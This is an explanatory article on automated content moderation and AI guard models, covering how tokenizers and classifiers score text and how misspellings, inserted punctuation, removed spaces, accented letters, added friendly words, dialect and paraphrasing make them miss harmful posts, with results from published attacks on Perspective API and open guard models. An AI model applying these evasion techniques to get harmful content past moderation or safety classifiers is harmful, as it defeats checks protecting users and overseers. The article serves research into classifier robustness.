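# Evading Automated Content Moderation Through Wording, Grammar and Dialect

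## How automated moderation reads text and makes mistakes

Automated content moderation is the use of software to decide whether a post, comment, message or chatbot prompt breaks a rule, and what to do if it does. The software may delete the text, hide it behind a warning, limit who sees it, or queue it for a person to review. Social networks, online games and companies that sell AI chatbots rely on it because people write far more than any staff could read.

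Moderation software has to judge a text by its characters and their order. People can express the same message in many ways, so different spelling, word choice or grammar can lead the software to a different decision about the same message. Some writers vary their wording deliberately to get past a filter, while others do so without thinking, because they mistype or write in a dialect (a variety of a language with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation).

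Platforms have filtered spam and searched for banned words for decades. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a short history written for the digital-rights group EFF, date the shift to machine learning to around 2017, when Facebook called its use of AI against violent extremist content "fairly recent". In 2020 the pandemic abruptly cut the number of human moderators while social media use rose, so platforms began relying more heavily on automation and have continued to do so.

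### Word lists, classifiers, guard models and refusals

The oldest tool is the word list. An administrator lists forbidden strings of letters, and a program searches each post for them and blocks the post or overwrites the match. This method costs little to run and its decisions are easy to explain, but it doesn't account for context. Early swear filters often blocked the name of Penistone, a town in Yorkshire, because it contains "penis". A forbidden word also gets through if its spelling isn't on the list. Administrators can add more spellings, but each one could also match harmless text.

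Instead of using a list, a text classifier scores a text for a category such as hate or threat. Engineers collect example posts, people label each one, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. Social platforms use the score to decide how to handle a post. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes hate speech classifiers that send a post to a human reviewer when their confidence is moderate and remove it automatically only when their confidence is very high.

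AI products now use classifiers too. These classifiers, called guard models, screen what goes into or comes out of an AI system, and are often language models themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes the usual arrangement, in which an input guard checks the user's prompt before the main model receives it and an output guard checks the answer before the user sees it. The output guard can catch a harmful reply to an innocent-looking request. Some products have only one of the two guards. Some guard models also accept a written policy along with each text, so an operator can change the rules without retraining the model.

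The chat model sits behind the input guard and can also decline to answer, but this refusal is separate from a guard model's flag. Developers train the chat model on examples and feedback until it turns down certain requests, so a refusal is one of the replies it can generate. The operator normally gets no score with it and has no threshold to adjust. The chat model can therefore refuse a prompt that the guard let through, and the guard can flag a prompt that the chat model would have answered harmlessly. WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, judges separately whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal, and whether the reply is harmful.

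### One sentence through a classifier

Suppose someone posts the comment "Nobody wants you here, you pathetic clown", and a classifier checks it for harassment. (The numbers and word splits below are invented, but the steps are the standard ones.)

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, the units that the classifier works with. The tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands of entries, which its makers built by counting which strings of letters appear frequently in a large body of text. Common words have their own entries, and the tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces. Every word in this example is common enough to be a single token, including "pathetic" and "clown".

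Each token corresponds to a long row of numbers, a vector, whose values come from training. The layers of the classifier then adjust every vector in light of the others, so that "clown" after "pathetic" ends up with different values from "clown" in a sentence about a circus. At the end the classifier condenses the whole text into one vector *h* and computes *z* = *w·h* + *b*, where the weights *w* and the constant *b* also come from training. A last step squeezes *z* into the range from 0 to 1:

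score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

If *z* comes out at 1.6, the score is 0.83. The program flags any text that scores above a threshold set by the operator, so with a threshold of 0.80 it flags the comment. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) describes a small guard model, DuoGuard, that works much like this. It computes a score for each of twelve risk categories and marks a text as unsafe if any score exceeds 0.5.

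Now suppose the writer types "pathetick". The vocabulary doesn't contain that spelling, so the tokenizer splits it into pieces, perhaps "path", "etic" and "k". A human reader barely notices the misspelling, but the classifier now receives three tokens in place of one that occurred in many insults in its training data, and the first of the three is more common in sentences about hiking. If *z* drops to 0.9, the score is 0.71 and the comment passes. The score is the same whether the writer misspelled the word to evade the filter or by accident.

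Changing the tokens doesn't always change the verdict. If the training data contained plenty of misspelt insults, the pieces may have much the same effect as the whole word, and the rest of the sentence is still hostile. The original score also matters. A comment at 0.83 needs only a small drop to fall below a threshold of 0.80, whereas one at 0.99 needs a much larger drop. Changes of grammar work differently, since every token may be ordinary and only the combination rare. Researchers have to measure how often any of these changes alters a verdict in practice.

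Guard models built on language models often write out a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe", instead of giving a score. The operator may still have to make a choice similar to setting a threshold. For example, Alibaba's Qwen Guard has a third label, "controversial", and the operator has to decide whether to let texts with that label through.

### False alarms and misses

A classifier can flag harmless text (a false alarm) or fail to flag harmful text (a miss). Its detection rate, which many papers call recall or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful texts that it flags. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags.

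Take 1,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful and 900 harmless, and run them through one imaginary classifier at three different thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 90 | 10 | 135 | 765 | 90% | 15% |
| 0.80 | 70 | 30 | 27 | 873 | 70% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 60 | 9 | 891 | 40% | 1% |

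Every row uses the same classifier and the same scores, so only the threshold differs. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.50 catches 20 more harmful posts but wrongly flags 108 more harmless ones. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 wrongly flags 18 fewer harmless posts but misses 30 more harmful ones. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better classifier.

Which error to prefer depends on the product. Artificial Analysis suggests that social platforms and consumer chatbots should lean towards letting harmless text through, and that clinical tools and child safety systems should lean towards catching everything. Kayyali reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed its preference in January 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that it would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content". This change moves Meta down a row in the table.

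A classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are right, also depends on how common harmful posts are. At the 0.80 threshold, 70 of the 97 flagged posts are harmful, so precision is 72%. If only 10 posts in 1,000 were harmful, a classifier with the same error rates would flag 7 of them along with about 30 harmless ones, and precision would fall to roughly 19%. Harmful posts are usually rare on real platforms, so even a low false alarm rate can mean that most flags are wrong.

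This makes some of the figures that companies publish easy to misread. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected what eight large platforms reported under the EU's Digital Services Act for the second half of 2025, covering images and video as well as text. Facebook reported that its automated moderation had an accuracy of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52. The recall figure means it missed nearly half of what it should have caught, but accuracy can easily round to 1.00 when nearly all content is harmless. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram. Because people post hundreds of billions of items there in a quarter, that could still mean hundreds of millions of mistakes. The percentage is a share of all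 content, so it doesn't show the false alarm rate or how many of the removals were wrong.

### Reliance on automation in 2026

The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, to which online platforms must report their moderation decisions in the EU, lists 3.8 billion decisions over 180 days, 43% of them fully automated. The share varies widely between platforms, though some of the variation may come from how they report. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok fully automated 91% of its decisions in late 2025, while X labelled almost none of its decisions as automated even though they came nearly instantly. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their summary reports but marked no individual decision as fully automated. It is clearer that automation is increasing than how much moderation is automated now. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content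 review staff with AI*, cites a Financial Times report from June that AI tools handled half of Meta's content review and that the company wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. According to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), that goal applies to specific content formats.

Accounts differ on whether the newer systems handle unusual wording better. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says they understand slang and fast-changing code words, but the early results it lists concern scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation, and none measures slang. In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they shouldn't. Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) reports Meta's reply that in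 its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be right, since an average can improve while a minority of users fare worse.

### How far guard models differ

Outsiders can't easily test a platform's internal classifiers, but anyone can download an open guard model. Harsh and colleagues ran 14 of them on 79,331 English texts in eight categories of harm, from violence to profanity. Detection rates ranged from 84% for Qwen Guard to 16% for MetaHateBERT, an older type of classifier built only for hate speech. Larger models weren't reliably better. Qwen Guard has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while GPT-OSS Safeguard, an OpenAI model with 20 billion, caught 25%.

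Harsh and colleagues rank the models by detection rate but don't report false alarm rates, which considerably change how the models compare. Readers can calculate the false alarm rates from the detection rates, the precision figures and the number of texts of each kind.

| Guard model | Detection rate | Precision | False alarm rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 84% | 69% | about 46% |
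| Nemotron Safety | 77% | 75% | about 31% |
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as safe | 47% | 89% | about 7% |
| Llama Guard | 33% | 79% | about 11% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 25% | 81% | about 7% |
| MetaHateBERT | 16% | 65% | about 10% |

Qwen Guard ranks first only if the operator treats "controversial" texts as unsafe. At that setting it catches 84% of harmful texts, compared with 25% for GPT-OSS Safeguard, but it also flags nearly half of the harmless ones. If the operator lets controversial texts through, Qwen Guard catches 47% of harmful texts, with about the same false alarm rate as GPT-OSS Safeguard. It therefore still performs better, but the rest of the gap between 84% and 25% comes from counting controversial texts as unsafe.

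About 85% of the benchmark's texts, including every harmless one, got their labels from the scores of Perspective API, an earlier automated toxicity classifier. For those texts, the benchmark measures the guard model's agreement with another classifier, so some of the "errors" may be cases where the guard model was right.

A model may also miss a text because it wasn't built to detect that kind of content. Meta's Llama Guard missed about 19% of texts in the categories that Harsh and colleagues class as explicit and 83% in those they class as implicit. They suggest that it relies on matching keywords rather than on meaning, but it also missed 88% of profanity, which keyword matching should catch. It more likely missed the profanity because its list of hazards has no category for swearing. To test whether wording alone changes a verdict, researchers need a matched pair, meaning two texts with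 the same message that differ only in the feature under test.

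## Deliberate and incidental changes to wording

If two texts carry the same message and a classifier flags only one of them, it has usually made a mistake on one or the other. When it judged the original correctly, the mistake is in the reworded version, which researchers call an adversarial example. Write *x* for the original text, *x′* for the reworded one and *f* for the classifier's verdict. Then *x′* is an adversarial example if

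- *f*(*x*) is right,
- *x′* means the same as *x* to its readers, and
- *f*(*x′*) differs from *f*(*x*) and is wrong.

The comment with "pathetick" meets all three conditions. It is also a bypass, because the classifier correctly flagged the original but missed the altered version. The definition also covers the opposite error, where a classifier passes a harmless text but flags a rewording of it.

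Other definitions are narrower. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count only inputs that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, so an accidental "pathetick" wouldn't qualify. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, list four constraints that an attacker may have to meet: the new text should keep the meaning, stay grammatical, share most of its characters with the original, and not look tampered with. The character and grammar constraints fit dialect badly, because putting a sentence into another dialect can change many words at once, and a grammar checker built for Standard American English (SAE), the variety that developers use to train and test most English classifiers, may mark regular dialect grammar as an error. According to *The King is Naked* (2021),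 most language research adopted computer vision's idea of a robust model as one that withstands minor changes to its input. A dialect shift, which puts the same message into another dialect, often isn't a minor change in that sense.

### Whether two texts mean the same

A program can change every pixel value in an image by too little for the eye to detect, so the picture still shows the same thing. Text can't be changed by such small amounts, because there is no letter halfway between "a" and "b". Readers can see every change, and changing one word can reverse the message.

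Distance isn't a perfect guide for images either. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel makes a large numerical difference, though viewers barely notice the shift. But a change to an image is safe if the numerical difference is small enough. Text has no equivalent, so someone has to ask readers about a change or use a program that predicts their answers.

Many published attacks did poorly when researchers asked people whether the altered text kept its meaning. Morris and colleagues examined two programs that swap words for synonyms until a classifier changes its verdict. One of them turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier changed its verdict on the film review from positive to negative, which was arguably correct for the new wording. On a scale from 1 to 5, people's agreement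 that the changes preserved the meaning averaged 3.28 for one program and 2.70 for the other. Morris and colleagues think the minimum should be 4. When they tightened one program's checks on meaning and grammar, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

For a larger survey, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy showed 378 people reviews altered by nine such programs. Readers misclassified 28% of the altered reviews and 11% of the unaltered ones, so the alterations account for roughly 17 percentage points of the error. They correctly classified 87.5% of one program's output but only 55% of the output of two others, which is close to guessing. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) likewise reports that many adversarial texts lose the original meaning. A high success rate for an attack therefore means little unless someone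 has checked that the rewordings keep the original meaning.

Whether a classifier should change its verdict on a reworded message can also depend on the moderation rule. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) describes language-model rewordings that got past all four commercial classifiers tested, and notes that the model sometimes replaced the offensive words. A threat in politer words still breaks a rule against threats, so a classifier that lets it through has made an error. But if the rule forbids profanity, a text without profanity complies, and the classifier is right to change its verdict even though the message is the same.

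Who the readers are also matters. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a boxing match and crops the picture to escape a copyright filter. The viewers can see the cropping but don't mind, because they want to watch the match. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that an attacker could fool only with an undetectable change, and found no compelling example. People who reword posts are in a similar position. Their followers only have to understand the message, so it matters little that every change to a text is visible. For the same reason, people who know the dialect should judge whether a dialect version keeps its meaning.

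### Intent, selection and natural use

Papers often call a wording either "adversarial" or "natural", as if these were opposites. That runs together three questions which can have different answers.

Changes to wording differ in three ways. The first is why the writer made the change. It is deliberate if the writer made it to alter the classifier's decision, and incidental if it came about for any other reason, such as habit, dialect or error, and altered the decision anyway. The second is selection, meaning whether anyone tested wordings on the classifier and kept the ones it misclassified. The third is whether people in some community write this way regardless of the classifier.

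An argument by Gilmer and colleagues about who moves first explains why selection matters. A procedure that doesn't use the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of texts, however strange, so the defender can collect samples and train on them. If the procedure uses the model, its output changes whenever the defender retrains, and earlier samples may no longer help much.

| Case | Meant to evade? | Selected against the classifier? | In natural use? |
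|---|---|---|---|
| A habitual dialect speaker posts a threat | No | No | Yes |
| Someone notices that dialect posts survive, and switches to dialect | Yes | Indirectly, through other people's posts | Yes, if the writer knows the dialect well |
| Someone writes "unalive" from habit | No | Possibly, by earlier users | Yes |
| A learner makes a grammatical error | No | No | Yes, among learners |
| A program converts a text into dialect | Depends on who runs it | Only if someone keeps the versions that pass | Uncertain |

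A dialect speaker who posts a threat may well intend harm without intending to evade a filter. The same writer would use the same grammar in a harmless post, such as a question about the weather.

A case close to the switching one occurred in China in November 2022. Taylor (2022), in the Fortune article *Chinese social media users have discovered a way …*, reported that residents of Guangzhou were complaining in Cantonese about lockdowns on the social network Weibo, and that their posts stayed up. (Taylor calls Cantonese a dialect, though many linguists class it as a separate language from Mandarin.) Another user noticed and advised, "Learn Cantonese well, and go across Weibo without fear." A local who had always written in Cantonese and a newcomer who took this advice could have posted the same sentence, one incidentally and the other deliberately.

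These posts were political criticism, not abuse, and the evidence that Cantonese protected them is weak. Users could see the surviving posts but not the removed ones, and Taylor gives no count of either. The posts could also have survived because human censors read only Mandarin, without any failure by a classifier.

Some people now use "unalive", a substitute for "kill", even when they have no filter to evade. The linguist Adam Aleksic told WILL, a public broadcaster in Illinois, that the word began in a 2013 Spider-Man meme and later spread on TikTok, where people discussing mental health needed a way past the filters. It became part of algospeak, the substitute words that users adopt to avoid real or supposed automated penalties. By 2024 a museum in Seattle was using it in a text about Kurt Cobain's suicide. Some children now learn "unalive" before "suicide", according to the Deccan Herald.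 A pupil who uses it in an essay on Hamlet isn't evading moderation, though the word may owe its popularity to earlier users who believed that it got past filters.

A learner's error is the clearest example of an incidental change, and there is good evidence that ordinary edits cause failures even when nobody has selected them to fool a model. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) studied naturally occurring edits to passages in reading comprehension tests. In 210 cases, a model that had answered correctly gave a wrong answer after an edit. Human readers could still find the right answer in 86% of those cases.

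Conversion by a program is harder to categorise as deliberate or incidental, because people can use the same software in different ways. If the program applies fixed rules without reference to the classifier, no one is selecting wording for its ability to pass, even if some of the output happens to get through. Selection does occur if the user generates twenty versions and posts the one that passes. Only speakers of the dialect can settle the separate question of whether they would recognise the result as their own.

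Selection can happen without anyone planning it. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) is a collection of 5,002 harmful posts that had escaped moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. A language model then picked out the posts that showed signs of evasion. The platforms' filters had already removed the unsuccessful attempts, whether or not the writers had tested their wording. The collection is useful for comparing classifiers on hard material, but it can't show how often rewording works because it lacks the failed attempts.

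### Average case and worst case

The difference between incidental and deliberate failure can be put mathematically. Take a harmful message *m*. Let *R*(*m*) be the set of allowed rewordings, meaning those that keep the message, and let *D*(*m*) describe how often people actually use each of them. Let miss(*x′*) be 1 if the classifier fails to flag *x′* and 0 if it flags it. Then, averaging over messages in both cases,

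average miss rate = E[miss(*x′*)], with *x′* drawn from *D*(*m*)

worst-case miss rate = E[max miss(*x′*)], with the maximum taken over *R*(*m*)

A classifier's average miss rate across wordings measures how often it fails when writers aren't trying to evade it. The worst-case rate applies when a writer always finds a rewording that works if one exists. If every message has 20 equally common wordings and the classifier misses exactly one of them, the average miss rate is 5% and the worst-case rate is 100%.

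An average miss rate also depends on whose writing is measured. A 5% miss rate overall could consist of 2% for nine-tenths of writers and 32% for the other tenth. If that tenth writes in a particular dialect, the moderation system misses a much larger share of violations in that dialect than the overall rate suggests, even though nobody is trying to evade it.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard between these two, under which a model should withstand most changes to an input but not necessarily all. If "most" meant 95%, the classifier with one bad wording in 20 would pass. That may protect ordinary writers from errors well enough, but it doesn't stop a person who can keep trying new wordings.

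How quickly such a person succeeds depends on the number of tries. If the classifier misses each rewording with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one miss in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.05 and *k* = 20, this gives 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Fourteen tries are enough for a better than even chance, and 45 are enough for a 90% chance.

However, independence is a strong assumption. Twenty rewordings of one threat share their content and probably many of their words, so a classifier that catches one is likely to catch the next. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines the case where *p* varies from item to item. The formula still holds for each item separately, but the average over all items rises more slowly than it would if every item had the average *p*. All four rows below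 start from an average miss rate of 5%.

| How the 5% arises | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every message has a 5% chance on each try | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| Chances spread evenly from 0% to 10% across messages | 5% | 22% | 58% | 90% |
| Half the messages have a 10% chance, half have none | 5% | 20% | 44% | 50% |
| The classifier misses 5% of messages in any wording and catches the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

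In the bottom row the tries are perfectly correlated, so rewording achieves nothing. In the second row some messages have a very close to zero chance of getting through, so 10% are still blocked after 100 tries, compared with under 1% in the top row. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that when enough items have chances near zero, the share still unsuccessful shrinks as a power of *k*, not exponentially.

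A writer who learns from failures can also do better than independent attempts would. In the example with 20 wordings, a writer who picks at random each time, with repeats, has a 64% chance of finding the one that gets through in 20 tries, while a writer who tries each wording once is certain to find it. The same 5% average is therefore compatible with a success rate of anywhere from 5% to 100% after 20 tries, and only data on repeated rewordings of the same messages can narrow that range.

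Some threats get past a classifier even when nobody retries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same one-minus-a-product calculation to estimate the probability that at least one of *n* different queries is riskier than some limit. If 1,000 people each post one threat, a classifier with a 5% miss rate lets through about 50. Other users can then see which posts stayed up and copy their wording.

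In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a language model paraphrase chatbot responses and ran the paraphrases through six guard models, without selecting for paraphrases that fooled the guards. Among responses that a guard had first scored as confidently unsafe, between 36% and 75% flipped to safe, depending on the guard, while fewer than 1% of the confidently safe ones flipped to unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos count a response as flipped if even one of its paraphrases changes the verdict, so the average flip rate per paraphrase could be much lower. For example, if each response had ten independent paraphrases and each had a 7% chance of flipping the verdict, about 50% of responses would count as flipped.

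The figures for unsafe responses warrant some caution. Several are as round as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that few responses fell into that group. A paraphrase that flips a verdict may also correct an error rather than introduce one, as it would for the refusal "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", which a guard scored as unsafe in one example.

### A search through errors that people make

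*It's Morphin' Time!* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) presents Morpheus, a program whose changes fall between deliberate and incidental. It alters only inflections, the word forms that mark features such as tense and number. Second-language learners often get these wrong, and many dialects have different rules for them.

Morpheus goes through a sentence one word at a time. For each noun, verb or adjective, it lists the other inflected forms of the same part of speech, usually fewer than five. It tries each form in the sentence and keeps the one that most increases the target model's error. It then moves on to the next word with that change in place, and stops once the model fails completely. Morpheus changed "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" to "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?", and a question-answering model that had given the year 2018 now output that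 there was no answer.

Tan and colleagues also ran a version that chose inflections at random, so readers can compare the average effect of these changes with an approximate worst case. They tested question answering and translation, not moderation. The scores, out of 100, measure how closely the output matches a reference answer or translation.

| Model and task | Unchanged text | Random inflections | Searched inflections |
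|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, answerable questions | 81.2 | 74.1 | 57.5 |
| SpanBERT, answerable questions | 88.5 | 84.9 | 69.5 |
| Transformer-big, English to French | 43.2 | 30.4 | 20.6 |

For BERT, an early language model from Google, random changes lowered the score by 7 points, and changes chosen by Morpheus's search lowered it by 24. For its variant SpanBERT, the search lowered the score about five times as much as random changes did. The translation model was so fragile that random inflections alone caused more than half of the loss. Morpheus fixes the form of each word before moving to the next, so it can miss combinations that would do more harm, and the true worst-case scores may be lower.

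The search clearly selects these sentences, but they are also somewhat natural because people do make errors of this type. Online raters thought a person could plausibly have written about 95% of the most damaging ones, and that about 92% probably kept the meaning. Native speakers of American English were stricter and thought no human had written 14% of the altered questions. But a sentence that someone could have written isn't necessarily one that people often write. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Morpheus finds the errors that hurt a particular model rather than those learners typically make.

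BERT's score of 57.5 therefore doesn't show how well it would do on questions from real learners. Its 74.1 doesn't either, because the random version inflects every eligible word at random, while learners get many words right and make some mistakes much more often than others. Tan and colleagues hope to help speakers of dialects such as African American English (AAE) as well as learners. But dialects follow rules, so their speakers repeat the same few patterns, which a model may handle much better or much worse than random errors.

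Two further results support the argument about selection. BERT's score fell only to 70.1 on sentences that Morpheus had found by attacking a different model, compared with 57.5 on sentences found by attacking BERT directly. Tan and colleagues then gave SpanBERT extra training on text with altered inflections. After this training, it lost about 2% of its score on the questions from the original search, down from 22%. It lost about 5% when they ran the search again on the retrained model, so the training still helped, but less against a search that could adapt.

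### Where intent matters

As with "pathetick", the score doesn't depend on why someone typed the text. The writer's reasons also don't affect whether a verdict is wrong, which depends on the message and the rule. If a habitual dialect speaker and someone trying to evade moderation post the same threat in the same words and the classifier lets both through, it has missed two threats, and knowing the writer's reasons doesn't help either victim.

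Intent does matter when a platform decides whether to penalise the writer. Before suspending someone for repeatedly posting illegal content, an online platform must weigh circumstances including the number of such posts, their seriousness and, "where it is possible to identify it", the user's intention, according to the EU's Digital Services Act as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The act's rules on complaints, in the version published by the Council of the EU, treat misjudging the content and imposing a penalty that the user's conduct doesn't warrant as separate grounds for reversing a decision. Punishing a writer for evasion could therefore be wrong even if the platform was right to remove the post.

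Intent also belongs in the threat model, the description of who might attack a system, what they know and what they can do. Someone trying to evade a filter may test many wordings, watch the results and change approach when the operator retrains the classifier. A chatbot's immediate refusal gives this person quick feedback, while a platform that quietly limits who can see a post gives much less. People who write in their own dialect aren't reacting to the classifier, so the operator can measure its errors on their writing once and expect the result to hold for a while. An evader looks for wording that the filter misses, but incidental changes also cause false alarms, which affect people who have done nothing wrong.

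A determined evader may not need to reword anything. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered material and relies on the system's normal error rate. The imaginary classifier that caught 70% of harmful posts at a threshold of 0.80 would let three in ten such attempts through. A defence that blocks clever rewordings but misses more unaltered harmful posts makes this attack easier.

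## Evasion through spelling, word choice and coded terms

Different rewordings make a classifier fail at different steps. A full stop in the middle of an insult changes how the tokenizer splits the word. The tokenizer processes a code word made of ordinary letters normally, but the classifier misses it because nothing in its training linked the word to its second meaning.

### Altered characters and spacing

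The shallowest changes alter only the characters within or between words. The writer replaces a letter with a digit or an accented letter, adds punctuation inside a word, or adds or removes spaces. Readers still recognise the word from its shape and the rest of the sentence, but the tokenizer matches exact characters, so it no longer finds the word in its vocabulary.

*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known early test of Perspective API, the toxicity classifier from Google and its Jigsaw team. The classifier had a demonstration site where anyone could enter a phrase and see its score. Hosseini and colleagues took nine abusive sample phrases from the site, about subjects such as climate change and the US election, and altered the offensive words with stray punctuation, extra spaces, and doubled or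 swapped letters. This lowered the scores from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%. Adding a single full stop inside "stupid" took one phrase from 86% to 2%. An alteration that worked in one phrase usually worked in others too.

Nine phrases are enough to show that such failures exist, but too few to show how common they are. In Hosseini and colleagues' attack, the writer tries different changes until the score drops. They also noticed that Perspective was fairly robust to random changes in toxic words, so the low scores came partly from choosing changes that worked.

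In a larger test, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (*All You Need is "Love"*, 2018) rebuilt seven hate speech classifiers from four earlier papers and applied six automatic changes to the hateful posts in each test set. Five worked with whole words and two with short runs of letters. The word-based classifiers replaced any word outside their vocabulary with a single marker meaning "unknown". If a writer deletes all the spaces, the whole post becomes one unknown word, so the result depends only on how the classifier scores that marker. A letter-based classifier still finds most of the letter sequences it learned.

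The table gives results for one classifier of each type. F1 combines precision and detection rate into a score from 0 to 1. Gröndahl and colleagues altered only the hateful posts, so a lower F1 means the classifier missed more of them.

| Change to the hateful posts | F1, letter-based classifier | F1, word-based classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Two letters swapped inside words | 0.60 | 0.40 |
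| Digits in place of letters | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| A space added inside words | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| All spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| 10 to 50 common words added at the end | 0.48 | 0.27 |

An F1 of zero means that the classifier caught nothing, and all five word-based classifiers scored 0.01 or less once the spaces were removed. The difference between the columns is only partly due to the classifiers' design, because the letter-based one was trained on Wikipedia comments and the word-based one on tweets. Training data made a good deal of difference to two copies of another word-based design, which were trained on different sets of tweets. When spaces were added to posts, one copy fell from 0.76 to 0.43 and the other from 0.69 to 0.08.

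Newer tokenizers split an unfamiliar string into pieces, as with "pathetick", so the classifier still receives those pieces when a writer runs words together. But small differences in how a classifier prepares text can still determine whether it catches altered wording. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained two related language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to detect toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying, then tested them against a program that replaces plain letters with accented ones. The program flipped at least 99% of RoBERTa's correct flags and at most 13% of BERT's. Their version of BERT strips accents before it tokenizes the text, while RoBERTa keeps them.

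### Misspelling

A misspelt word usually still sounds like the original, so people can read it easily, while the classifier receives unfamiliar tokens. But some misspellings confuse readers, as when a program that generates typing errors turned "dumb" into "dub", a different word.

Le and colleagues therefore collected misspellings that people had actually written. They took 18 million texts from nine datasets, gave each word a code for how it sounds, and grouped the spellings that shared a code. To find variants of a word, their program looks up its group and keeps the spellings that differ from the word by only a few letters. This produced over 600,000 variants. Many were probably not meant to evade moderation, since people also repeat letters for emphasis or use capitals to turn a name into an insult, as in "democRATs".

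These variants are more realistic than machine-made ones. Of the variants that Le and colleagues' method produced for five common swear words, 82% had been used by at least 50 Reddit users, compared with 52% of those from the program that made "dub". Online workers and professional annotators also thought that texts with the collected misspellings kept their meaning better and looked more like human writing.

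Le and colleagues then tested Perspective on 200 toxic comments. It scored 0.95 on the unaltered comments, 0.90 when a random quarter of the words in each sentence were replaced with human misspellings, and 0.82 when half were replaced. They call this score precision, but if every comment in the set is toxic, precision would always be 1 because no flag could be wrong, so the score is presumably the detection rate. If so, Perspective missed 5% of the unaltered comments and 18% of those with half their words misspelt. Few people misspell half their words, so ordinary errors would probably reduce detection less.

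When a program instead searched for the misspellings that most reduced a classifier's score, Perspective's score fell to 0.12, which would mean a miss rate of 88%. The program could use machine-made misspellings as well as human ones, so choosing the most effective ones doesn't explain the whole difference between 18% and 88%. That difference is still much larger than the one between unaltered and randomly misspelt comments.

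### Added words

A writer can also leave the insult unchanged and surround it with harmless words, which readers ignore. The tokenizer splits every word correctly, but the classifier fails when it condenses the whole text into one vector. Friendly or neutral words move that vector towards the harmless texts in the training data, which lowers the score.

Gröndahl and colleagues point out that hate speech differs from most things people classify because one hateful sentence makes a post hateful, however friendly the rest is. Classifiers usually let evidence that a post is harmless offset evidence that it is hateful. This is why letter-based classifiers, which coped well with extra spaces, did badly when the researchers appended common words. The most effective method removed all the spaces and added one affectionate word. It lowered the F1 of word-based classifiers to 0.01 or less and that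 of letter-based ones from 0.75 to about 0.53.

Adding a word can also cause a false alarm. In the same experiments, Perspective's toxicity score for "You are great" rose from 0.03 to 0.82 when the sentence included a common swear word. Hosseini and colleagues had inserted "not" into their nine abusive phrases, producing wording such as "not stupid" and "not idiots". The scores fell only to between 65% and 84%, so the insulting word affected them far more than the negation did.

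### Perspective API since 2017

Google improved Perspective soon after the first attack. When Gröndahl and colleagues retested the nine altered phrases in 2018, their average score had risen from 0.14 to 0.72. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* reports that Perspective's later guidance recommends a threshold of at least 0.7. At that threshold, all nine phrases would have escaped detection in 2017, but only three in 2018. The improvement did not extend to every method, since removing spaces and adding a word still brought all nine below 0.40. Developers can easily train a model on published examples, so good results on those examples are weak evidence that it will catch new alterations.

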